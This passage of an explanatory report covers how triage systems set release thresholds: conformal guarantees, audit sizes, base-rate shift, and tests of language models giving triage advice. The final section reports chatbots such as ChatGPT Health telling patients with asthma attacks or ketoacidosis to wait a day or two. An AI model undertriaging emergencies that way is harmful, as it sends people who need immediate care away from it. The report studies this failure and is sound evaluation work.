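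A stronger guarantee is that the miss rate at this particular hospital is below the limit, with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were *a*, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* emergencies would be (1 − *a*)^*n*. The hospital needs enough emergencies to reduce that chance to 5%. This formula, from *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026), gives the following minimum numbers for a service that tests a single threshold. The last two columns assume that 0.66% of calls are emergencies.

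| Limit on miss rate | Emergencies needed, average promise | Emergencies needed, 95% confidence | Labelled calls, average promise | Labelled calls, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 2,900 | 8,900 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 7,400 | 22,600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 15,000 | 45,300 |

These are the best cases, because they assume that the system misses none of the emergencies in the sample.

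Testing several thresholds further increases the number of cases needed, since each threshold is another chance to pass by luck. Li and Yu tested many policies on chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic and limited how often the system took no action on a patient with an abnormal scan. Guaranteeing a 1% limit would have required at least 1,233 such patients, but they had 366. If they had chosen one policy in advance, they would have needed 459. In their skin-lesion data, the system made no serious errors on 42 squamous-cell carcinomas, but after correction for all the tests, the true error rate could have been as high as 21.6%. Their method therefore did not certify a 5% limit for that cancer, although it did for serious lesions as a whole.

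When Syed and Yasaei skipped the correction and picked the most permissive threshold that had met the 5% limit on past alarms, it broke the limit on new alarms in two-thirds of runs. Correcting for all 885 combinations of settings in their original plan was safe, but in the stricter of their two tests, only one run in 15 could certify any policy. Choosing a shorter list of settings on separate data raised that to eight in 15. A triage service should likewise pick one threshold by weighing the harms, then check its miss rate on fresh cases.

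### Tests on patients

Conformal triage in its current form dates from 2024, when researchers applied it to brain scans. Li and Yu describe it as a method that sorts cases into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups and guarantees how often the "low-risk" and "high-risk" labels are right. The low-risk guarantee limits the risk among released cases, so it has the weakness already described when emergencies are rare.

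*I don't know* (Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich, 2025) reports the largest test in emergency departments. It uses 560,486 adult visits to three American hospitals to train and test a model that predicts disposition, broadly whether a patient is admitted or goes home. A conformal step lets the model output "don't know".

| Required confidence | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
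| No conformal step | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| 60% | 4.9% | 74% | 95% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 88% | 99% |

Deferral removed many of the mistakes, but with a sensitivity of 88%, the model still missed roughly one in eight of the patients it should have picked out, even though it handed a third of all patients back to staff. "90% confidence" evidently did not guarantee that it would catch 90% of them. Disposition is also a poor stand-in for urgency, since some patients can safely wait for hours before being admitted.

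Kwon and Kim (2026) factor costs into the choice of which cases to defer. Qiang and colleagues say their method, added after the model is trained, combines calibrated probabilities, conformal prediction and unequal costs. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of what is probably the same work, describes a test on early sepsis detection. The developers chose the deferral threshold with the lowest expected cost on past cases, and deferring 20% of patients roughly halved the error rate among the rest. That error rate includes both misses and false alarms, so it could halve with little change in the number of septic patients the system missed.

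StratCP, a Harvard method described in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026), gives separate guarantees for the patients the system acts on and those it defers. It first selects patients for immediate action while limiting the expected share of wrong calls among them, for example to 5%. It then recalibrates using only past patients it would also have deferred, and gives the clinician a short list of possible diagnoses for each new deferred patient. Recalibration is needed because deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a guarantee calculated on all patients may not hold for them.

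In a test that predicted a gene mutation in brain tumours, 4.6% of StratCP's positive calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for ordinary conformal prediction, which exceeded the 5% limit. The task closest to releasing a patient was identifying people with brain tumours who would survive at least 18 months. StratCP's selections were correct 95.4% of the time, compared with 77.7% when following the model's preferred answer. A second paper titled *Act or Defer* applied StratCP to health records and found the largest gains for rarer and more serious outcomes.

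These are good results for diagnosis, where the conditions are fairly common among the patients tested. A dispatch service that copied the 5% limit for its releases would get no protection, since far fewer than 5% of its callers may have an emergency. It would have to set the limit well below the share of callers with emergencies, which would require far more labelled cases.

A system can also meet a coverage guarantee while leaving most cases to a human. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) aimed for 90% coverage in predicting preterm births from the electrical activity of the womb, and came close. But 72.7% of the predictions included both labels, preterm and term, so those cases would have gone to a human. Anyone buying a conformal system should ask for the review rate as well as the guarantee.

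### Patients whom the average leaves out

The bound 1 − *a*/*b* also applies within the emergencies. If severe allergic reactions make up 1% of emergencies, a system with a miss rate of 1% could release all of them and still meet its guarantee. The same is true of groups of patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) reports that a method with 90% coverage overall had only 82% among hospital patients with few missing measurements. In the study by Syed and Yasaei, 2.9% of the silenced alarms were genuine when all the signals were present, but 7.5% were when the pulse signal was missing.

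A service can set a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs its own 99 emergencies for a 1% limit, or 299 for the stronger promise. For small groups, releasing no cases at all is more realistic. Syed and Yasaei note that this would affect few alarms in their data, where 6% lacked a pulse signal.

The guarantee also fails if new cases differ from the old ones in other ways. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports coverage of 90.4% on images from the original source but 84.2% on images from elsewhere, against a target of 90%.

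### Emergencies nobody hears about

All these calculations need the true outcome of each past case, but a service is least likely to know the outcomes of patients it released. If it assumes that patients it hasn't heard from were fine, or leaves them out of the data, it will not count the missed emergencies among them.

Unrecorded emergencies can seriously distort the threshold. Suppose the current system releases every case below 6%. Of the nine emergencies with risks from 2% to 80%, the service never learns about the two at 2% and 5%. However many more emergencies it records, none will score below 6%, so the method will set the new threshold at 6% or higher and certify it, even though the true miss rate at 6% would be about two in nine. Recalibrating every year would make the problem grow, because each new threshold would hide more emergencies and raise the next threshold.

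A silent trial before launch helps with this. Li and Yu recommend one in which the model scores every case but staff decide as usual. No emergency then goes unnoticed because the model released the case, but the service still loses track of callers whom staff sent home.

After launch, the best remedy is an audit in which the service picks released cases at random and finds out what happened to each one. Li and Yu's formula can also set the size of the audit. The invented system releases 8,000 of 10,000 cases, including 4 of the 100 emergencies. A 10% limit on its miss rate would allow 10 emergencies among the 8,000, or 0.125%. If the service followed up about 2,400 released cases and found no emergencies, it could be 95% confident that the rate among released cases was below 0.125%.

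A system that should pass would probably fail an audit of that size, because at the true rate of 0.05%, the chance of finding at least one emergency among 2,400 cases is about 70%. An audit of 10,000 released cases is more useful, because the service could find five emergencies, the expected number, and still show that the rate was below about 0.105%. A line that released 240,000 calls a year would have to follow up about 4% of them.

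Sampling more heavily near the release threshold finds more missed emergencies per follow-up. The service could audit one in five of the 1,000 riskiest releases and one in 50 of the other 7,000, for a total of 340 follow-ups. To estimate the total missed, it would count each emergency found in the riskier group as 5 and each one found in the safer group as 50. But a single unlucky find in the safer group would add 50 to the estimate, so this design is better for finding a badly placed threshold than for proving a low miss rate.

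Complete follow-up matters more than the size of the audit. If the service can't trace 100 of the 10,000 people in its sample, the sample could contain as many as 105 emergencies instead of five, which is too many to support the guarantee. Those 100 people are also unlikely to be typical, since someone in intensive care can't answer a follow-up call. Linking the sampled calls to hospital and death records is therefore much safer than ringing people back.

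## What happens when emergencies become rarer or more common?

When emergencies become rarer, a smaller share of alarms are real, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When they become more common, the share rises. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and warns of cardiac arrest. The model had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, and about 0.66% of the calls were cardiac arrests. The table applies that sensitivity and specificity to 100,000 calls at three base rates.

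| Base rate | Arrests | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 330 | 280 | 50 | 2,591 | 10% |
| 0.66% | 660 | 561 | 99 | 2,583 | 18% |
| 1.32% | 1,320 | 1,122 | 198 | 2,566 | 30% |

One alarm in ten is real at the lowest base rate and nearly one in three at the highest. Arrests quadruple across that range, but total alarms rise by only 28% because most alarms are false at all three rates. A manager who counted only alarms could easily overlook the increase in arrests.

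The share of arrests among calls without an alarm also rises, from 0.05% to 0.2%. A limit on the risk among released cases can therefore fail when emergencies become more common, while a limit on the miss rate still holds if emergencies look the same as before.

### Correcting the risk scores

The table assumes label shift, meaning the base rate of emergencies changes but emergencies and non-emergencies each look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the model labels 5% of patients as positive. Pneumonia causes the same cough in both months, but in an epidemic a larger share of the people who cough have pneumonia.

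The opposite assumption is covariate shift, in which different patients arrive but the risk for any given patient stays the same. If more 80-year-olds come to a hospital, the base rate may rise even though the risk for an 80-year-old with chest pain hasn't changed. A calibrated model that takes the patient's age as an input needs no correction in that case.

Under label shift, the correction is simple. The odds of a risk *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

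corrected odds = model's odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) uses Bayes' theorem to correct a model's scores when the base rate changes. If a model trained at a base rate of 1% scores a call at 0.2%, and the base rate then doubles to 2%, the corrected score is about 0.4%.

1. The call's odds are 0.002/0.998, or about 0.0020.
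2. The base-rate odds rise from 0.0101 to 0.0204, a factor of 2.02.
3. The corrected odds are about 0.0040, which is a risk of 0.40%.

At the 0.33% release threshold from the earlier example, the system would have released this call before the change but should now defer it. The service can instead keep the original scores and lower the threshold to about 0.17%, with the same result.

The same formula corrects scores from a model trained on equal numbers of emergencies and non-emergencies, a common practice when emergencies are rare. If the true base rate is 1%, a score of 50% from such a model means a risk of 1%.

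### Three policies as emergencies become rarer

When the base rate changes, a service has to decide whether to keep the same cost ratio, sensitivity or review rate.

The next table compares these policies for 100,000 invented calls. The scores follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.95, and the costs and the reviewer's error rates come from the worked example. For simplicity, the system only releases or defers calls and never escalates them. The cutoffs apply to the model's uncorrected scores.

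| Policy | Base rate | Cutoff | Emergencies released | Review rate | Reviews per emergency found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start | 1% | 0.33% | 51 of 1,000 | 25.3% | 27 |
| Fixed cost ratio | 0.5% | 0.67% | 45 of 500 | 16.6% | 36 |
| Fixed cost ratio | 0.1% | 3.3% | 26 of 100 | 4.7% | 64 |
| Fixed sensitivity | 0.5% | 0.33% | 25 of 500 | 25.0% | 53 |
| Fixed sensitivity | 0.1% | 0.33% | 5 of 100 | 24.7% | 260 |
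| Fixed review rate | 0.5% | 0.32% | 25 of 500 | 25.3% | 53 |
| Fixed review rate | 0.1% | 0.32% | 5 of 100 | 25.3% | 266 |

If the cost ratio stays fixed and the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the cutoff on the original score rises tenfold, from 0.33% to 3.3%, and the reviewers' workload falls to about a fifth of what it was. The system then also releases emergencies that score between those two cutoffs. These are people with vague or unusual symptoms, whom it would have sent to a nurse when emergencies were more common.

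When emergencies become rarer, keeping sensitivity fixed leaves the cutoff where it was. The nurses do almost as much work as before but find one emergency in 260 reviews instead of one in 27, which may make it harder for them to stay alert.

A fixed review rate gives nearly the same result here, because almost all the reviewed calls are non-emergencies. In practice, though, services have a fixed number of nurses, not a fixed review rate. If calls doubled at a base rate of 1% and the nurses could review no more than before, the system would have to release about 13% of emergencies instead of 5%, even though nobody had decided that missing an emergency was less serious.

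### Releasing a larger share of emergencies

When emergencies become rarer, keeping the cost ratio fixed minimises total harm, but the chance that the system releases a person with an emergency rises from 5% to 26%. That person is just as ill as they would have been when emergencies were common. A service that had promised to catch 95% of emergencies would also break its promise.

The case for accepting lower sensitivity is that keeping the old level would do more harm than it prevents. At a base rate of 0.1%, keeping it would take about 20,000 more reviews and cause about 4,000 more false alarms, and the nurses would catch 19 more emergencies. Each extra emergency caught would take roughly 1,060 reviews and 210 false alarms. In the worked example, the combined harm of those reviews and false alarms is about 318 times that of one false alarm, while a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false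 alarm. A service that kept its sensitivity fixed would be acting as if a miss were about 1,000 times as bad. The number of released emergencies also falls, from 51 to 26, when the cost ratio stays fixed.

But the cost ratio may not stay fixed, because a false alarm is less likely to delay help for another emergency when emergencies are rarer. If false alarms did no other harm, halving the number of emergencies would double the cost ratio, and the cutoff on the original scores would hardly move. Keeping the sensitivity fixed would then nearly minimize total harm. These two goals conflict most where false alarms mostly waste money or staff time.

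The reason the base rate fell also matters. Suppose the service still gets 1,000 emergencies but twice as many non-emergency calls, perhaps because a new app makes it easier to ask for help. The base rate halves, and a system with a fixed cost ratio now releases about 90 emergencies instead of 51. The extra calls also make delays more likely. A service should therefore track the number of emergencies as well as their share of calls. Anyone who approves a fixed cost ratio should see what share of emergencies the system would release at the lowest base rate the service expects.

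### What changes the base rate in practice

The share of calls that are emergencies can vary with the time of day. *Why and when citizens call for emergency help* (Møller, Ersbøll and colleagues, 2015) analysed two years of emergency calls in Copenhagen. Among calls with a complete code, dispatchers gave top priority to 39% between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. and 31% between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. These are the dispatchers' judgements, so they may differ from the share of true emergencies. Under pure label shift, a risk of 10% by day would become about 7% at night. But the callers' problems also change, with calls about intoxication peaking at night and calls about wounds and accidents around noon. A model can learn these patterns if the time of the call is one of its inputs, as in the Nanning study, and the service should not then correct for the hour again.

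Epidemics cause larger changes, and a service may have no past data on them. Jeffery, D'Onofrio and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in Emergency Department Visits and Hospital Admissions in Health Care Systems*, followed 24 emergency departments in five US states in early 2020. Visits fell by 41.5% to 63.5%, depending on the state, while the share of visits that ended in admission rose by 22% to 149%. Admission rates stayed level when visits first dropped and rose only when local COVID-19 cases increased, so a fall in patient numbers is a poor guide to the base rate.

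Data from a California trauma centre allow a rough test of whether the COVID-19 pandemic was a label shift. *Emergency Department Utilization and Patient Acuity in the Setting of Care-Seeking Hesitancy* (Frazier, Modallalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that, excluding patients with COVID-19, admissions rose from 26.0% of visits before the pandemic to 28.0% during it, which multiplies the odds of admission by 1.11. If only the base rate had changed, the odds for patients with the same recorded characteristics should have risen by the same factor. After adjustment for sex, age, triage grade and diagnosis, the odds rose by a factor of 1.09, close to the expected 1.11.

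With the COVID-19 patients included, the admission rate rose to 32.3%. The factor should then have been 1.36, but the adjusted figure was still 1.09. Most of the increase apparently came from patients whose records looked different, so multiplying everyone's odds by 1.36 would have greatly overstated the risk for someone with a broken wrist. The test is approximate, partly because a triage model doesn't have the final diagnosis.

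In spring 2020, cardiac arrests in New York became more common and the patients changed too. Lai, Lancet and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics Associated With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrests and Resuscitations*, counted 3,989 resuscitations by ambulance and fire crews between 1 March and 25 April 2020, compared with 1,336 in the same weeks of 2019. The patients were four years older on average, and 36% had diabetes, up from 26%. Where crews recorded the first heart rhythm, the share of patients with no electrical activity rose from 61% to 78%. A base-rate correction could account for the tripling but not for the change in patients. New York was an extreme case. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the epidemiology of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* pooled many studies and found a 39.5% rise in annual incidence.

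Heat seems to change the kind of call more than the share of serious ones. *Impacts of extreme heat on emergency medical service calls in King County* (Calkins, Busch Isaksen and colleagues, 2016) reports that on hot days in the area around Seattle, basic ambulance calls rose by 8% and calls that needed paramedics by 14%. The two figures use different definitions of a hot day, so they don't give an exact base rate, but they suggest that the share of serious calls rises modestly. Paramedic calls for heat illness and dehydration rose about sevenfold. *Ambulance Attendance in the State of Queensland, Australia* reports that attendances increased by 9.3% during heatwaves, with substantial rises in dehydration, sepsis and alcohol or drug use. A model trained on data from mild months has few examples of such patients, and correcting its base rate can't make up for that.

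A new referral route can suddenly change the base rate. In 2008, a Dutch emergency department merged its evening and weekend entrance with a family doctors' service, so that patients could no longer bypass the family doctors. *The Impact on Emergency Department Utilization and Patient Flows* (Thijssen, Wijnen-van Houts and colleagues, 2013) reports that the number of patients who came without a referral fell from 36,139 in three years to 181 in the next three. The share of visits that ended in admission rose from 25% to 35%. Another emergency department in the city had closed shortly before the merger. Thijssen and colleagues also suggest that hospital doctors may admit referred patients more readily, so part of the increase may reflect a change in what counted as a reason for admission.

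The remaining patients were also different. *Self-referring patients at the emergency department* reports that in another Dutch hospital, 49% of self-referred patients had injuries, compared with 20% of the others, and 39% were urgent, compared with 65%. When self-referred patients stop coming, fewer of the non-emergencies are minor injuries such as sprained ankles, so label shift is a poor assumption. An AI agent placed ahead of a triage line has a similar effect because it removes the easiest non-emergencies, which raises the base rate among the remaining callers and leaves the non-emergencies that are harder to recognise.

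### What a correction did to lung-cancer patients

The lung-cancer audit by Li and colleagues followed what happened to individual patients after a base-rate correction. The researchers trained models on 420 patients, of whom 59.8% died within two years, and applied them to 123 patients from another collection, of whom 28 (22.8%) did. A safe system would leave the patients who died within two years for human review.

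Li and colleagues randomly divided the 123 patients into three groups and repeated this 200 times. They used 31 patients to fit a correction that multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, chosen so the average risk matched the observed death rate. They used another 31 to set conformal thresholds with an error limit of 10%, and the last 61 to test the result. The table gives the averages for a model based on clinical data. The review rate includes patients the system flagged as urgent.

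| Method | Review rate | Event patients released |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all patients, no correction | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold for all patients, after correction | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for events and non-events | 95.6% | 1.7% |

After the correction, the system needed less than half as much review, but it released two in five of the patients who went on to die. Overall conformal coverage only fell from 91.7% to 91.0%, so the correction would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only coverage and workload.

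As intended, the correction lowered risk scores that were too high for the new patients. But the single threshold depended mostly on the 77% of patients who survived, and some patients who died had scores just as low. Of the released patients, 14.8% died within two years. Under the two-action rule, releasing a group with that risk makes sense only if a miss is less than about six times as bad as an unnecessary review.

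Separate thresholds protected patients who had events mainly by releasing hardly anyone. The calibration group had seven events on average. In about 77% of the random splits, it had fewer than the nine needed for a 10% limit, so the system could release no one. The shortage of events, which Li and colleagues cite as the reason, can't fully explain the low release rate. When the calibration group had 61 patients, it almost always had enough events, but the review rate was still 85.1%. The clinical model also ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of only 0.689, so the system couldn't release many of them safely.

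The correction changed almost nothing for a second model, which was based on features of the patients' scans. With a single threshold, this model released about 41% of event patients both before and after the correction. The danger therefore comes from using one threshold for everyone, and a correction may or may not reveal it. Li and colleagues also tried a conformal method that assumes label shift. It released 84.5% of event patients with the scan-based model and no patients at all with the clinical model.

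This is one small cohort assembled from past records, and the 200 splits reuse the same 123 patients. Li and colleagues excluded another 88 because of missing data or incomplete follow-up. Death from lung cancer within two years is also very different from an emergency that needs help in minutes. The 39% and 95.6% figures shouldn't be applied to a dispatch centre, where emergencies are rarer and a single threshold would protect them even less.

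### Detecting a shift

The quickest way to estimate a new base rate needs no outcomes at all. If the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same as before, then

base rate = (share of cases with an alarm − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This is the two-outcome case of the method used by Lipton and colleagues. They also show that, under label shift, the mix of the model's outputs changes only if the base rate changes, so a service can test for a shift by comparing this month's outputs with last year's.

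Small errors can distort the estimate when emergencies are rare. The accuracy figures from Copenhagen imply an alarm on 3.14% of calls, but the model flagged 5,847 of 169,049 calls, or 3.46%, perhaps because the two counts exclude different calls. Using 3.46% in the formula raises the estimated base rate from 0.66% to 1.04%. The model processed about 2,400 calls a week, so an estimate from one week would also have a margin of error from chance alone of about 0.8 percentage points, more than the base rate itself. A month of calls would reduce that margin to about 0.4 points, enough to detect a doubling of the base rate but not a 25% rise.

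Saerens and colleagues estimate the base rate from all the scores instead of counting alarms. Their method corrects every score using a guessed base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats this until the guess stops changing. On artificial data, with a model trained on equal numbers of each outcome, it estimated a true base rate of 20% as 21.4% and one of 10% as 14.7%. Counting predicted outcomes gave 24.2% and 18.1%. Both methods overestimated the base rate, and by more when the outcome was rarer, so there is reason for caution at a base rate of 1%.

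Neither method can detect when the label shift assumption is wrong. If a heatwave brings healthy but dehydrated callers who set off false alarms, both will wrongly report a rise in emergencies. Checking whether the inputs have changed helps. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of an input has moved from the training data. Values of 0.1 to 0.25 indicate a moderate change, and higher values indicate a large one.

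Williams and colleagues trained a model on visits to an Australian emergency department in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. The presenting complaint had an index above 0.25 in all but one quarter. The admission rate changed little, staying between 28% and 33% each year, and the average AUC was slightly higher than in training. But the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. A service that monitored only the admission rate and the AUC would have missed that the model's scores had become too inaccurate to use with a threshold.

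A fall in the AUC suggests that something besides label shift has happened, because the AUC depends only on how the model's scores are distributed within emergencies and within non-emergencies. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, found that the AUC of an admission model in Southampton fell from 0.856 to 0.826 when the pandemic began. At the same sensitivity, the model raised more false alarms among patients who went home. Its average precision, which summarises positive predictive value over many thresholds, rose, but only because more of the patients needed admission. In the first weeks of March 2020, the drop in AUC was too small to distinguish from chance, although the mix of patients had already changed visibly.

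Human triage grades also do not reliably show when emergencies have become more common. At the California trauma centre, deaths per visit rose by a third among patients without COVID-19, but their average triage grade barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.84 on the five-level scale.

### When to reset the threshold

A service should react faster to a rise in emergencies than to a fall. In the invented example, leaving the cutoff unchanged adds harm equal to about 1,340 false alarms per 100,000 calls when the base rate doubles from 1% to 2%, compared with about 730 when the rate halves. The service can therefore reasonably lower the cutoff on early signs, such as a jump in high scores during a local outbreak, and raise it again only when confirmed outcomes support that.

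Small changes in the emergency rate do not justify adjusting the cutoff. The difference in that rate between day and night in Copenhagen would move a cutoff of 0.33% to about 0.48%, a smaller effect than most services' uncertainty about the cost ratio. Frequent adjustments would also make it harder to determine later which cutoff was in use when the system missed an emergency.

If the inputs show that patients are presenting differently, the service should stop clearing the affected kinds of case without human review until it has new outcome data for them. During a heatwave, for example, every caller with dizziness or confusion could go to a nurse. Correcting the scores only for the new base rate would make them look more precise than they are.

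Regular retraining helps with slower changes. In the Australian study, Williams and colleagues found that retraining every six months worked as well as every three and roughly halved the growth in the calibration error. But they retrained on all past data, so a recent change had little weight. The number of beds needed also became harder to predict, even with retraining.

New data may also arrive too late. A 1% limit on the miss rate requires data from 15,000 calls, which the model in Copenhagen would need about six weeks to process. In New York, daily resuscitations peaked within six weeks of the first confirmed COVID-19 case. A service that expects epidemics or heatwaves should choose its emergency cutoffs in advance and decide what will trigger them.

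## Where do language models draw the line in triage?

A language model that advises patients has to turn its estimate of risk into a recommendation, even if nobody has specified a threshold or how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Its training, its instructions and the form of the question determine how high the risk has to be before it recommends going to hospital. The best-known test of this involves ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

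### The stress test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) used 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes, written by clinicians and covering 21 specialties. Three physicians independently assigned each vignette an urgency level (AAFP, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*), based on 56 guidelines from medical societies (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). The four levels were stay at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see one within 24 to 48 hours (C), and go to the emergency department now (D).

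The vignettes came in pairs, one with objective data such as vital signs or laboratory results and one with only symptoms and history. The researchers made 16 variants of each by changing the patient's race and sex and by adding or leaving out a barrier to care and a remark that played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses, 64 of which concerned clear emergencies.

The chatbot undertriaged 33 of those 64, or 51.6%. It told patients with worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) to see a doctor within a day or two. It also told about two-thirds of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. But it recognised strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

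epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that remarks playing down the symptoms made less urgent advice much more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If 10% of patients would otherwise get less urgent advice, such a remark would raise that to about 57%. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

The headline figure leaves out 24 of the 60 vignettes, or 384 responses. In these, the physicians agreed that the patient needed prompt attention but disagreed on whether that meant going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within two days. Leaving them out makes sense for counting clear errors, but it means the figure is little help in judging how models handle borderline patients, who are most affected by where a system sets its threshold.

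OpenAI called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", because ChatGPT conversations don't usually unfold like this. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued in the paper that if a system misses emergencies when given clean clinical information, it is unlikely to do better with incomplete accounts from patients.

### Four vignettes behind the headline

The 64 emergencies are variants of only four vignettes, which describe one asthma attack and one case of ketoacidosis, each with and without objective data. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in the released data that 28 of the 33 misses were asthma. The chatbot therefore missed 88% of the asthma variants and 16% of the ketoacidosis variants.

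The 51.6% is the average of those two rates. The same chatbot would have missed 23% of emergencies if one in ten had been asthma and the rest ketoacidosis, and 80% if the proportions had been reversed. Treating the 64 responses as independent patients gives a confidence interval of about 40% to 63%, but an interval calculated from two conditions can't show how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

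Even the asthma label is open to dispute. In the version without data, the patient could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, and a physician who audited the reanalysis did not think the emergency department was the only defensible advice. That is one physician's opinion against that of the three who set the original levels, but most of the headline result depends on this label.

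Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the 60 vignettes to six other models. The original test had required a single-letter answer, forbidden clarifying questions and limited the model to the information in the message. The researchers varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately. The table shows the results for the four emergency vignettes.

| Question | Answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
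|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the original restrictions | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Letter | 21% |

All the undertriaged free-text answers fell into the 24-to-48-hour category. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two language models acting as judges coded the main recommendation as 24 to 48 hours. About 60% of all free-text answers contained a similar conditional instruction.

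Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this is reasonable first advice for someone who has a glucose meter and will reply. But it leaves the patient to apply the threshold, which is risky if the patient is confused or tends to play down symptoms. The study can't show which happens more often, because neither this test nor the original one let the conversation continue.

OpenAI is therefore right that the format matters, but the results don't show that ordinary conversation is safer. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma vignette, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in every run when they could write freely. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia.

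### Recovering a cost ratio from a model's answers

Yamin and colleagues used the same vignettes to examine whether the chatbot failed to recognise the emergencies or recognised the risk but set its threshold too high. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. Using separate queries prevented the model from adjusting its probability to justify its decision.

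Suppose a model gives five patients probabilities of an emergency of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and sends only the last three to hospital. Its threshold lies between 5% and 10%. Under the two-action rule, it acts as if a missed emergency is between 9 and 19 times as bad as a needless visit. Real decisions don't always split cleanly at one probability, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to them and used the probability at which "yes" and "no" were equally likely as the threshold. A single threshold per model explained roughly 80% to 100% of the decisions.

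When the prompt didn't say how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, all the models leaned towards safety, but by very different amounts. How far a model leaned also changed with its level of reasoning, so a hospital that switched reasoning off to save money could change its triage policy without knowing it.

Models differ even more on the Nigerian vignettes in *IyawoBench v2.0*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 immediately referred all 100 emergencies and 51 of the 60 patients who could have waited until later that day. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, immediately referred only 23 of the emergencies and put off the other 77 until later that day.

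On the 576 responses left after excluding borderline cases, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. All the models were good at ranking emergencies above non-emergencies, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99.

The best of those defaults depends on the base rate of emergencies. Suppose one model catches 94% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 12%, and another catches all of them with a false-alarm rate of 28%. In the test, where 11% of cases were emergencies, the second model raises about 21 extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught. On a phone line where 1% of calls are emergencies, it would raise about 264. A service that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should choose the second model for the test cases and the first for the phone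 line.

### What happened when the prompt stated a ratio

Yamin and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying how serious a miss was compared with a needless visit, from 100 times less serious to 100 times more. The models generally adjusted in the intended direction. When GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, was told that a miss was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in false alarms.

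Lowering the threshold normally causes more false alarms. Here it can catch more emergencies without adding any, because each emergency vignette accounts for 16 of the 64 emergency cases, so recognising one more vignette catches another quarter of all emergencies. A hospital shouldn't expect the same result with real patients.

GPT-5.4 set thresholds that closely matched the stated ratio, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so only with reasoning. Without it, their thresholds stayed within a narrow range regardless of the ratio in the prompt. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their thresholds in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but by less than the ratio required, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1. This is a problem for triage, where a high ratio is easy to justify. Giving the models the threshold itself instead of the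 ratio produced similar results.

### Was the threshold to blame?

Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's undertriage came from an unstated bias against sending people to hospital, not from poor recognition of emergencies. They acknowledge that the choice of threshold can't explain all of it, since the chatbot caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would catch at the same false-alarm rate.

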